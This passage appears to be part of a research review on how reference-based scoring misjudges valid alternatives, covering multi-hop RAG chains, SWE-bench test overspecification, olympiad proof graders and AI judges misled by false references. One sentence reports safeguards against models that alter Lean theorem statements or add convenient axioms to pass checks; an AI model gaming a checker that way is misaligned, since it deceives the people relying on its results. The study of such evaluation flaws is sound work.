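Of the 631 distinct chains, 521 (83%) were valid. They make up only 8% of the 6,203 answers without a reference link, because two thirds of those answers gave no chain. About a quarter of the answers that gave a chain were valid.

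The true number may be higher because the researchers excluded direct links between the endpoints, although some are surely correct (their instructions to the systems give "Mickey Mouse → Walt Disney" as an example of a good link). They also did not check answers that matched one reference link and then took another route.

However, the judges did not assess a control group of chains that matched the reference, whose validity rate would have shown how strict the standard was. Some reference chains would have failed it, since 312 of the 2,066 adapted MuSiQue questions have at least one reference link that no document supports.

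### Does the ranking survive?

Bänziger and colleagues conclude that valid alternatives are common but do not change the ranking. The table supports this, because the five systems stay in the same order on both datasets when the valid chains are added. They also report that the other systems gained about as much as ConRAG did. That is true on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the gains range from 48 to 61 answers, but not on MuSiQue, where they range from 20 to 70.

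The low validity rates of LightRAG and PathRAG affect the lower rankings. PathRAG produced the most distinct chains on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It would have overtaken Naïve RAG by 426 to 419 if all 73 had been valid, but it stayed behind because a third of them failed. On MuSiQue, LightRAG's low validity rate cut its lead over Naïve RAG from 23 answers to 8, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Differences in naming could change the ranking more than differences in route. If every near match and alias also earned credit, Naïve RAG would overtake LightRAG on MuSiQue by 397 to 370, and PathRAG would overtake Naïve RAG on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 523 to 497. Nobody checked whether those chains were valid. If they were valid at the same rate as each system's distinct chains, Naïve RAG would still overtake LightRAG, but PathRAG would remain just behind Naïve RAG. ConRAG stays first in all these versions,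 by at least 80 answers. The order of the weaker systems depends partly on how strictly the scoring matches names, the same problem BLEU had with synonyms.

### BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs

Researchers can check code by running it, so they don't have to rely on a judge's opinion alone. Suppose the reference program for the handshake problem calculates `n * (n - 1) // 2`. The program `sum(range(n))` looks different but also returns 45 for ten people. Changing the minus sign in the reference to a plus gives a program that looks almost identical but returns the wrong answer, 55.

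Researchers used to score generated code mostly by comparing its text with a reference, often using BLEU. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this method on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. They had OpenAI's Codex model write many programs for each problem, ran the programs to see which were correct, and calculated each program's BLEU score against the reference solution. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped so heavily that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. This shows that BLEU is unreliable for code, but the paper plots the scores for only four randomly chosen problems and gives no overall error rate.

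Chen and colleagues argued that no matching score can account for the huge number of programs that do the same thing as the reference. They proposed counting a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, short programs that check its behavior on particular inputs. Their problems had an average of 7.7 tests each. Developers already judged code this way, and researchers translating between programming languages had begun to do the same.

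### Tests written around one patch

Tests written with one solution in mind can still contain a reference, even though they do not compare texts. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from real open-source projects. The agent reads a bug report or feature request, known as an issue, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then grades the patch with hidden tests. Most of the important tests come from the developers' original fix and were meant to confirm that fix, not to accept every other valid fix.

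In one task, the agent must resolve an issue by making a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers' patch added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. Tests like these are a reference-based score with no partial credit. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check any behavior.

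OpenAI tried to remove these tasks when it created a smaller version of the benchmark, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported going back to 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found:

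- tests that enforced details of the original patch in 35.5% of the tasks, as with `get_annotation`
- tests for behavior that the description did not mention in 18.8%. In one case the original patch fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- other problems in 5.1%

OpenAI describes the total, 59.4%, as the share of tasks whose tests reject correct patches. Tasks in the "other" category do not clearly fit that description, and excluding them lowers the share to 54.3%, or 75 tasks.

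The audited tasks were far from a random sample, but even if none of the other 362 tasks had such tests, the 75 would make up 15% of the benchmark. The figure counts tasks rather than rejected patches, and a test that could reject a valid patch does no harm if every agent happens to make the choice the test requires.

Some agents may make the choice that a strict test requires because it was in their training data. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from a later version of the software. Overly strict tests can therefore favor a model trained on the original patch over an equally capable one that was not.

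OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher had judged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and a separate review by engineers had counted 249 (34.1%). Both totals include tasks whose tests are too lenient, so they overstate how many tasks reject valid patches.

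### Loosening the tests and regrading

Epoch AI, a research group, was less critical in its own review of Verified. It described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low and warned that reported scores might be too high. It also noted that the selection process favored tasks with clear descriptions and unambiguous solutions, so Verified should be one of the easier benchmarks to grade fairly.

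Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, audited the whole benchmark, not just the tasks that models found hard. Two AI judges read each task's description and tests, but not the original patch, and decided whether a reasonable, correct patch could fail the tests. A task was flagged as overspecified only if both judges thought so. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Among tasks that human reviews and agents' results had already shown to be overspecified or fair, they flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the fair ones.

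The researchers then checked the flags by running code. They collected 2,186 failed patches that the 30 best public submissions to Verified had produced for flagged tasks, leaving out any that broke existing features. Without seeing these patches, Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the issue left open. It was also one of the two judges, so the check is not fully independent of the flags. The loosened tests still had to reject the unrepaired code, accept the original patch and accept the patches that had passed before. They accepted 1,331 (61%) of the failed patches.

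Loosening tests lets more patches pass even if the original tests were fair, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed the original tests for these tasks, 29% passed the loosened ones. Most of these patches came from five tasks. The researchers inspected some of them and found that, in four of the five tasks, the patches missed a related case that the removed requirement had covered. Some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong for the same reason.

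A task from the code-checking tool Pylint shows both possibilities. The issue is a request for Pylint to store its data in a standard location, and it names the folder `~/.local/share`, but the tests require the cache folder. All 30 submissions failed the original tests and passed the loosened ones. A patch that uses the folder named in the issue should clearly pass, but the loosened tests would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue does not support.

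Counting all the newly passing patches as correct would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission's score and change the rank of 28 of the 30, by up to ten places. One submission using GPT-5.2 would gain 60 tasks and rise from 23rd to 14th. Only 43 tasks separated first from last in the original scores, so gains that differ by as much as 27 can easily reorder the submissions. ConRAG kept its place partly because its lead was so large. A penalty is more likely to change a ranking when the systems' scores are close and when it affects some systems much more than others.

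### Changing the instructions instead

Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, revised the benchmark in response to its flaws. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding 89. The most common problems were in the grading software or its environment. But in 156 tasks (21%), the main problem was that the tests required something the instructions omitted or contradicted.

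The engineers left those tests unchanged and added the missing requirement to the instructions, or discarded the task if the tests were at fault. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a computer, and the tests expected the name "Sample" where agents following the instructions reported "Sample.app". The engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch solved the task from the new instructions. The repair was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

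Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repair, every agent they tried failed 18 of these tasks. All the leading systems now solve 15. The agents evidently had the skill and lacked only a detail that the reference relied on but the original instructions left out.

This remedy removes false negatives by making the alternatives invalid. An agent that reports "Sample.app" still fails, but now it has ignored an instruction. That is reasonable for a file name. In mathematics, the same remedy would mean telling the solver which method to use. That would make the problem easier and leave no way to reward an original solution.

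### What an audit of rejected outputs can estimate

An audit like that of Bänziger and colleagues estimates how many rejected outputs are valid. The false negative rate is a share of all valid outputs, so calculating it also requires the number of valid outputs among those accepted. Suppose a score accepts 600 of 1,000 outputs and an audit finds that 100 of the 400 rejected ones are valid. The same audit result is compatible with very different error rates:

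| | All 600 accepted outputs are valid | Only 300 of them are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs in total | 700 | 400 |
| False negative rate | 100/700 = 14% | 100/400 = 25% |
| False positive rate | 0/300 = 0% | 300/600 = 50% |

The reported success rate is 60%. Correcting it for false negatives alone gives 70%, but if half the accepted outputs are invalid, the true rate is 40%. An audit of rejected outputs cannot find these false positives because it does not check accepted outputs.

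An audit of rejected answers can give a minimum for the false negative rate if its judgments are correct. In the multi-hop study, if every answer that matched a reference link was valid, the scoring rejected 8% to 18% of valid answers, depending on the system and dataset. If some matching answers were invalid, the rate was higher.

There is evidence that false positives are common in code too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for adding stricter tests to the benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. Aggarwal and Hu report that this changed the rank of all 30 leading submissions. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI auditor wrote further tests and rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in Verified.

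These audits can also produce false negatives. SWE-ABS had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests were tied to the behavior of the reference patch. SWE-Proof's auditor counted a test as evidence against a patch if the patch failed it and the reference passed. A valid patch can fail such a test if it behaves differently from the reference in a situation the issue doesn't specify.

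Measuring both false negatives and false positives requires random samples of accepted and rejected outputs. Judges should receive the two samples mixed together, without the original scores or the reference. Suppose 600 outputs were accepted and 400 rejected, and judges found 90 valid outputs in a sample of 100 accepted ones and 25 in a sample of 100 rejected ones. An estimated 540 accepted outputs and 100 rejected outputs would then be valid. The false negative rate would be 100/640, or 16%, and the false positive rate 60/360, or 17%.

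## Grading olympiad proofs with a model solution and a marking scheme

AI judges now often grade proofs written in ordinary prose, and researchers usually give them a model solution, a marking scheme or both. These materials make the judges' scores more accurate on average. It is harder to say whether they also lead judges to mark down valid proofs that use a different method, because the main studies of these graders do not report results separately for such proofs.

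### Seven points for a proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and similar competitions mark each proof from 0 to 7. A 0 means no progress, a 6 usually means a complete proof with a minor flaw, and a 7 means a fully correct one. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example of a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The solver must prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that is not a real number, and can earn:

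- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two of n related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, which must happen because only n − 2 positions are available
- 2 points for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that a polynomial like that cannot have only distinct real roots

The scheme also lists deductions and caps. For example, a solver who stops after finding the shared position gets at most 3 points. The last item accepts either of two proofs because the reference solution contains both. But the two items before it describe one argument, and a solver who avoids comparing coefficients has no obvious way to earn the four points for those items.

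This matters most for unfinished proofs. A complete, valid proof deserves 7 whatever its method, so a grader who recognizes that it is valid can ignore the marking scheme's items. With an unfinished proof, the grader has to estimate how much of the work the solver has done, and the items measure progress along the reference's route. Experts who reviewed AI-written marking schemes for Ma and colleagues noticed this problem. For one competition problem, the official scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the solver had proved, which allows for any method, while the AI-written scheme gave it for completing steps of the official solution.

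### Three ways to compare a grader with experts

Suppose an expert gives proof i a score of yᵢ and the grader gives it ŷᵢ. Over n proofs,

Mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) × Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Bias = (1/n) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

An MAE of 1 means the grader is off by one point on average. A positive bias means it is too generous overall, and a negative bias means it is too harsh.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

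QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (chance disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same proof. The chance disagreement is the average squared difference over every possible pairing of an expert's score with a grader's score. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, one error of four points counts as much as 16 errors of one point.

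None of these measures is designed to detect a penalty for unfamiliar methods. Consider an imaginary grader that marks four proofs:

| Proof | Expert | Grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, follows the reference | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Valid, uses another method | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| Invalid near-copy of the reference | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| No progress | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MAE is 1.5 and the bias is exactly 0. The observed disagreement is 4.5 and the chance disagreement is 16.9, so QWK is 0.73. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites 0.70 as an acceptable minimum for automated scoring in education. This grader would meet that minimum, although it gives the valid alternative and the invalid near-copy the same mark.

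### ProofBench

Ma and colleagues built ProofBench from 145 problems set by six competitions between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, and experts graded the resulting 435 proofs. The researchers told the experts to treat the marking scheme as a description of the expected route rather than a rigid checklist, and to credit valid alternatives. Two or more experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

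The researchers then had AI models grade the same proofs with different materials. The results for o3 were:

| Materials given to o3 | MAE | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.680 | +0.924 |
| Reference solution added | 1.330 | +0.478 |
| Marking scheme added | 1.069 | −0.381 |
| Both added | 0.964 | −0.008 |

Without a model solution or marking scheme, o3 scored proofs almost a point too high, and the other five graders scored them 1.0 to 2.6 points too high. Both the solution and the scheme lowered every grader's scores, and most of this reduction corrected the overscoring. In one case, o3 gave a proof 7 points without either and 1 point with both, because it then detected that a key inequality fails for some values.

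Adding a reference solution to the scheme may not be the only reason o3 became less harsh, moving from −0.381 to −0.008, because the instructions changed too. When o3 had only the scheme, it was instructed to follow the scheme exactly. When it had both documents, it was instructed to treat the scheme as advisory and accept other valid methods.

A separate test of the instructions helps distinguish the effects of the two changes. Three graders received both documents, with either the flexible instructions or strict ones that required them to award points according to the scheme.

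| Grader | Instructions | MAE | Bias | Agreement on order (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Flexible | 0.964 | −0.008 | 0.502 |
| o3 | Strict | 1.095 | −0.304 | 0.457 |
| o4-mini | Flexible | 1.367 | +0.762 | 0.476 |
| o4-mini | Strict | 1.266 | +0.396 | 0.443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flexible | 1.342 | +0.626 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strict | 1.231 | +0.316 | 0.475 |

With strict instructions and both the reference solution and the marking scheme, o3's bias was −0.304, close to the −0.381 it had with the scheme alone. So the flexible wording probably accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.37-point change, and the reference solution for less than 0.1.

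Strict instructions lowered all three graders' scores by 0.30 to 0.37 points. This made o4-mini and Gemini more accurate, because they had been too generous, but made o3 less accurate, because its average had already been right. Ma and colleagues add that a stronger model can work out which items of the marking scheme an unfamiliar argument satisfies, while a weaker one given the same freedom tends to award points the proof has not earned.

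The last column suggests that strictness made even the weaker graders worse at ordering the three proofs of each problem. Kendall's τ, which measures this ability here, fell for all three graders. The drops are small, and with only three proofs per problem they could be partly due to chance. We would expect such drops if strict grading took points from some proofs that deserved them, but Ma and colleagues do not show which proofs lost points.

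### Good proofs gained marks

For proofs that experts had scored from 5 to 7, o3 gave 0.8 points more on average when it had both the model solution and the marking scheme than when it had neither. For proofs that experts had scored from 0 to 2, its scores were 1.7 points too high without them. The materials therefore helped o3 separate good proofs from bad ones. This is strong evidence that comparison with a reference does not generally penalize valid proofs, because such a penalty should have lowered the scores of good proofs.

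An average gain could still hide a loss for unusual proofs if most good proofs follow the reference. Checking for this would require labels for each proof's method, which ProofBench doesn't have.

The closest substitute is an analysis of the grader's large errors. The final version of the grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs. It gave 10.8% of proofs more than one point too many and 12.2% more than one point too few. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two runs had missed the expert score by two points or more. Good proofs lost marks mainly because the grader:

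- penalized a false start that the solver had later abandoned
- deducted points twice for one mistake
- demanded justification for trivial steps

This list does not include unfamiliar methods. In the closest example, a proof used coordinates correctly but mislabeled a point, and the grader treated everything after that as unproved.

Some of the proofs that got too many marks closely followed the structure of the marking scheme but had a false central claim, much like the handshake solution that multiplies 10 by 10. So there is direct evidence that a proof can get undeserved marks by imitating the scheme, but no direct evidence that valid proofs lose marks for taking an unfamiliar approach.

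When ProofGrader chose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices. But a grader that always preferred familiar methods could do well on this test too, as long as each set of 16 included a good proof that used one.

### A different model in first place

ProofBench also shows that accurate average scores do not guarantee a correct ranking. Ma and colleagues report each grader's bias separately for the three models that wrote the proofs. Adding these biases to the experts' average scores gives the averages that each grader would assign:

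| Author of the proofs | Experts | o3 as grader | Gemini as grader | R1 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.86 | 2.49 | 2.77 | 3.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.53 | 2.84 | 3.95 | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 2.27 | 2.81 |

The experts ranked o3 first, but all three graders ranked Gemini first. Even o3, whose overall bias was close to zero, was 0.31 points too generous to Gemini's proofs and 0.37 points too harsh on its own. The experts scored the top two models only a third of a point apart, so a fairly small difference in treatment was enough to reverse their order.

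These figures give no evidence that unfamiliar methods caused the reversal. Gemini also wrote the marking schemes, so its proofs may fit them unusually well. Style is another plausible cause. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader sometimes rewarded an elaborate framework without checking that it worked, and one of their examples is a Gemini proof. Comparing the graders' errors on proofs that use the same method would help separate these explanations.

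### Choosing the nearest reference

A proof should lose fewer marks for its method if the grader compares it with a solution that uses the same one. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, automated this choice. They collected solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro process them in five steps:

1. It discards posts that are only discussion, lists the two to five main ideas of each remaining solution, and groups solutions with the same ideas in the same order. It keeps one representative of each group.
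2. It lists the main ideas of the proof it has to grade and finds the most similar representative.
3. It breaks that reference solution into main steps and smaller ones.
4. It divides 7 points among the main steps to make a marking scheme.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference, and awards points under the scheme.

The matching rule in step 2 first counts how many main ideas the two solutions share before they diverge. To break ties, it counts the ideas that appear in the same order anywhere in both. Suppose a proof uses ideas B, C and D. One reference uses A, B, C and D, and another uses B, X and Y. The rule picks the second reference because it starts with the same idea as the proof, although the first contains all three of the proof's ideas in the same order.

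The rule also has no option for "none of these". If an original proof shares no main idea with any reference, every comparison is a tie and the program chooses the first solution in the list. The proof then gets a marking scheme built for an unrelated method. Solutions from the forum posts may also be wrong, because the instructions keep attempts even if they may be incorrect.

Mahdavi and colleagues collected 385 AI-written proofs from MathArena, a platform that evaluates models on mathematics. They tested the method on a subset that excluded most of the proofs that scored zero. They also used 90 Gemini proofs of IMO shortlist problems. Experts had graded these on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to 1, 3, 5 and 7.

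| Grading method | MathArena MAE | MathArena QWK | Shortlist MAE | Shortlist QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Nearest reference | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Nearest reference and marking scheme | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Same, with points weighted by difficulty | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Same, with points for milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

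As in ProofBench, the marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution alone. The milestone version awards points for proving the same intermediate statement as the reference, or an equivalent one. This should penalize valid alternatives less than a scheme that prescribes how to prove the statement, although an unrelated method may not involve proving that statement at all.

Mahdavi and colleagues did not test a version that grades every proof against one fixed reference, so their experiment does not show how much the matching itself contributes.

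Their results do suggest that a penalty is most likely in partial credit. All the methods, including the one without a reference, separated complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well, and the large differences were in partial credit. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to assess an unfinished proof if it cannot complete the solver's approach, even if it can solve the problem another way. A reference that uses a different method does little to help with this.

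### MathArena's rule on other methods

MathArena's judge prompt, printed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), explicitly covers valid alternatives. If a proof uses a different but valid method, the judge should "map its steps to equivalent rubric checkpoints" and not deduct points just because a step in the scheme is missing. The wording closely follows Ma and colleagues' flexible instructions. But the same prompt also requires the judge to follow the scheme, so two judges could reasonably apply the prompt differently.

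The prompt is deliberately stricter about geometry proofs that rely on long calculations with coordinates or complex numbers. For the setup and calculations part of the grade, the judge may give full points, deduct one point for a single minor mistake, or give nothing. A correct calculation still earns full marks, but a flawed or incomplete one may earn less than an equally flawed proof in the traditional style.

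A narrow marking scheme can undermine a flexible grading rule. For the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the marking schemes from several reference solutions. Some excluded even minor variations of valid approaches, and the MathArena team had to revise most of the schemes substantially by hand. Small wording problems still misled the judges and caused much of their disagreement with human graders.

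After these revisions, the automated grades closely matched the final human-reviewed grades. Three AI judges scored each proof, with a second round of judging if they disagreed substantially, and the program took the lowest score. Gemini's proofs got 73.8% from this panel and 74.4% after human review. With Gemini as the only judge, they would have got 85.7%. The reviewers could read the judges' explanations, so the close match is weaker evidence than a match between independent grades would be.

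A very high score leaves little room for a penalty on unfamiliar methods. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on this olympiad, equivalent to losing 3 of the 168 points available over four attempts at six problems. Even if every lost point was a grading mistake, such penalties could not have lowered its score by more than 1.8 percentage points. This limit is almost uninformative for a model that scores 50%, because it could have lost up to half the marks that way.

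### When experts and graders share a scheme

In ProofBench, the AI graders used the same marking schemes as the experts, so comparing their grades is partly circular. Suppose a valid proof deserves 7 points, but two points' worth of its argument matches nothing in the scheme. If the expert and the AI grader both follow the scheme, they both award 5 and the measured error is zero. A better grader that awards 7 appears to be two points too generous.

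Ma and colleagues tested how much the shared schemes matter by giving o3 new ones:

| Marking scheme given to o3 | MAE | Bias | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the experts used | 0.964 | −0.008 | 0.502 |
| A new one by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.156 | +0.219 | 0.515 |
| A new one by o3 | 1.196 | +0.020 | 0.460 |

The paper describes the original schemes in this comparison as human, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those too. The new schemes came from the same model and prompt, yet o3's error was 20% higher with them. Differences in quality between individual schemes may explain some of the increase, but the most likely explanation is that o3's apparent accuracy depends partly on using the experts' allocation of points. Its agreement with the experts on the ranking of the proofs did not fall with the new schemes, so sharing a scheme may affect the exact marks more than the ranking.

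The instruction to credit other methods should have made the experts less dependent on the schemes. They may have ignored a scheme whenever it was unfair, but nobody measured how often they did. Studies of translation have produced conflicting results on whether seeing a reference biases human raters. ProofBench's experts could also consult an AI-written assessment of each proof, which could also have made the two sets of grades more alike.

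Experts could grade a sample of proofs before they see the marking scheme, so that it doesn't influence their grades. Official competition grades could also help. The jury of the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition in Hungary graded a set of AI-written solutions for MathArena without knowing that a model had produced them. Comparing AI graders with such juries would at least avoid having both rely on the same AI-written scheme, though one competition provides very few proofs.

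### Newer graders and near-copies

Ospanov and colleagues tested newer models on grading 48 proofs for problems from the 2025 USAMO. They made the proofs by inserting errors that should lose a specific number of points into correct reference solutions. Two experts also graded the proofs, and their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with the reference and the marking scheme, and the best QWK without them was 0.53.

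They also proposed a method called MABGrader. The model writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades, then judges how fair each justification is, and an algorithm selects which grades to examine again. The table compares MABGrader with the most common grade from 16 runs using Ma and colleagues' prompt. All the graders had the model solution and the marking scheme.

| Grader | QWK, most common grade | Bias | QWK, MABGrader | Bias |
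|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | +1.33 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | +1.89 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | +2.21 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Every test proof follows the reference apart from its inserted errors, so these results cannot show whether the grader penalizes other methods. ROSCOE's planted-error test had the same limitation. If anything, the design exaggerates the benefit of giving the grader a reference, because the reference always uses the same method as the proof being graded.

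The test is better suited to measuring the opposite error, giving too much credit, because the proofs are near-copies of valid solutions. With Ma and colleagues' prompt, three of the four graders gave them between 1.3 and 2.2 points too many. Resemblance to the reference may be part of the reason. On a larger set of AI-generated near-copies, adding the reference and the scheme raised the bias of the small Qwen3.5-9B from +0.63 to +3.23 and that of Qwen3.5-27B from −3.40 to +1.54. On ProofBench, where the proofs were not copies, the same materials lowered the average score given by every grader tested. Both Qwen models ran without extended reasoning, so stronger graders may be less easily misled.

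### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof checking accepts valid proofs by any method and needs no model solution or marking scheme. The solver writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and *Beyond Benchmarks* describes safeguards against models that alter the statement or add convenient axioms. Writing formal proofs is also hard. GPT-5.5 proved in Lean only 17% of 41 theorems from recent research papers. The check gives no partial credit, so a model that finds a correct argument but cannot formalize it scores zero, even if its method is conventional.

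## How AI judges treat answers that differ from the reference

An AI judge can use a reference to understand the problem and then assess independently whether an unfamiliar answer is right, or it can mark down any answer that doesn't match the reference. A conventional answer gets the same mark either way, so researchers have given judges incorrect references to tell the two behaviors apart.

### Physics answers marked against a false solution

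Will Yeadon and colleagues at Durham University tested AI marking of physics answers in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. They took GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks, most worth one or two marks. Three human markers, who had the reference answer, set the correct mark by majority vote. Five AI models then marked every answer under three conditions: blind (without a solution), with the correct solution, and with a false one.

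DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the false solutions by making one mechanical change to each correct solution, such as doubling the main number, introducing a factor-of-ten error or flipping a sign. The judges received identical instructions with the correct and false solutions. They were told to compare the answer with the solution and be strict, but to credit another method if it was clearly correct. The blind instructions did not ask for strictness, which slightly confounds the comparison between blind marking and the other two conditions.

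The table shows the average error as a share of the available marks and the correlation between the judge's and human rankings, all calculated over the full 1,151 answers.

| Judge | Error, blind | Error, correct solution | Error, false solution | Correlation, blind | Correlation, correct solution | Correlation, false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
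| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Average of the five marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

The correct solution made every judge more accurate than it had been with no solution, and the false one made every judge much less accurate.

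The human markers gave full marks to 652 of the answers, so a judge could err on these only by taking away marks they deserved. The judges took away about 4% to 12% of the marks when they had no reference solution or the correct one, and about 29% to 60% when they had the false one.

The correct solution mainly stopped the judges from accepting wrong answers. It did not improve their grading of these 652 answers, from which the five judges together deducted 7.9% of the marks without it and 8.4% with it. The improvement in the table therefore came entirely from the other 499 answers, where these averages imply that the error fell from about 19% to 8%.

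The cases in which all five judges contradicted the human markers follow the same pattern. When the judges had the correct solution, the number of worthless answers that got full marks from all five fell from 13 to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that got zero from all five rose from 9 to 12. Three extra cases are too few to establish a penalty, and the stricter instructions could explain them. The correct answers that the judges rejected were mostly estimates, differently rounded numbers and explanations with an unusual structure. For example, one answer gave the difference in length between two sports fields as 9.361 yards, while the solution gave 9.4.

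### Correct answers that got almost no marks

When Yeadon and colleagues averaged the marks the five judges gave using the false solution, a distinct cluster of answers had errors of 80% to 100%. These were correct answers that received almost no marks because they disagreed with the false solution.

The small mark totals help explain why the losses were so extreme. On a one-mark question, a judge can only accept or reject the answer, and the false solution changed the number that usually decided the mark. If the handshake solution ended in 90, for example, a judge that relied on it would give nothing to an answer of 45. An average loss of at least 80% on a one-mark question also means that at least four of the five judges rejected the answer, so one model's errors can't explain the cluster. Even on five questions worth several marks, some of them derivations, all five judges gave zero to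 answers that the human markers had considered fully correct.

But the judges did not always defer to the false solution. If they had, they would have rejected nearly every correct answer, and their rankings could hardly have kept a correlation of 0.59 to 0.74 with the human one. The paper describes the rank order as intact, which seems overstated, since DeepSeek's correlation fell from 0.817 to 0.589. These correlations also concern the ranking of answers, all written by GPT-3.5, so the experiment cannot show whether a false reference would change which model looks best.

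The judges had to return a mark without writing out any reasoning, which may have made them more likely to defer to the solution they were given. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step first, its error with the false solution fell from 0.369 to 0.253. However, DeepSeek's dedicated reasoning model did worse, with an error of 0.391, possibly because it used its longer reasoning to compare the answer with the solution rather than to check the physics.

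### Judges that overrule the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, reported what looks like the opposite problem, with judges often ignoring a false reference they were supposed to follow. The researchers gave each factual question two references, one true and one false, and two answers, one matching each reference. Thirteen judges marked all four combinations. A judge counted as accurate if it accepted answers that matched the reference it was given and rejected the others, even when that reference was false.

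On a set of science questions, replacing the true references with random false ones cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

Judges followed false references more often when they were plausible, which helps reconcile this with the physics results. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the random replacement for the true answer, Gianluigi Buffon, was Joyce John II, who was not a footballer, and the plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell by 22 points with plausible replacements, compared with 49 with random ones. A physics solution with one altered number is also plausible, at least to a judge that does not redo the calculation.

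The judges' accuracy fell most when a false answer matched a false reference, because they rejected the answer as untrue despite the match. It fell less when a correct answer was compared with a false reference. In that case, which Yeadon and colleagues tested, following the reference means rejecting the answer. Judges seem more likely to follow a false reference when that means rejecting a true answer than when it means accepting a false one.

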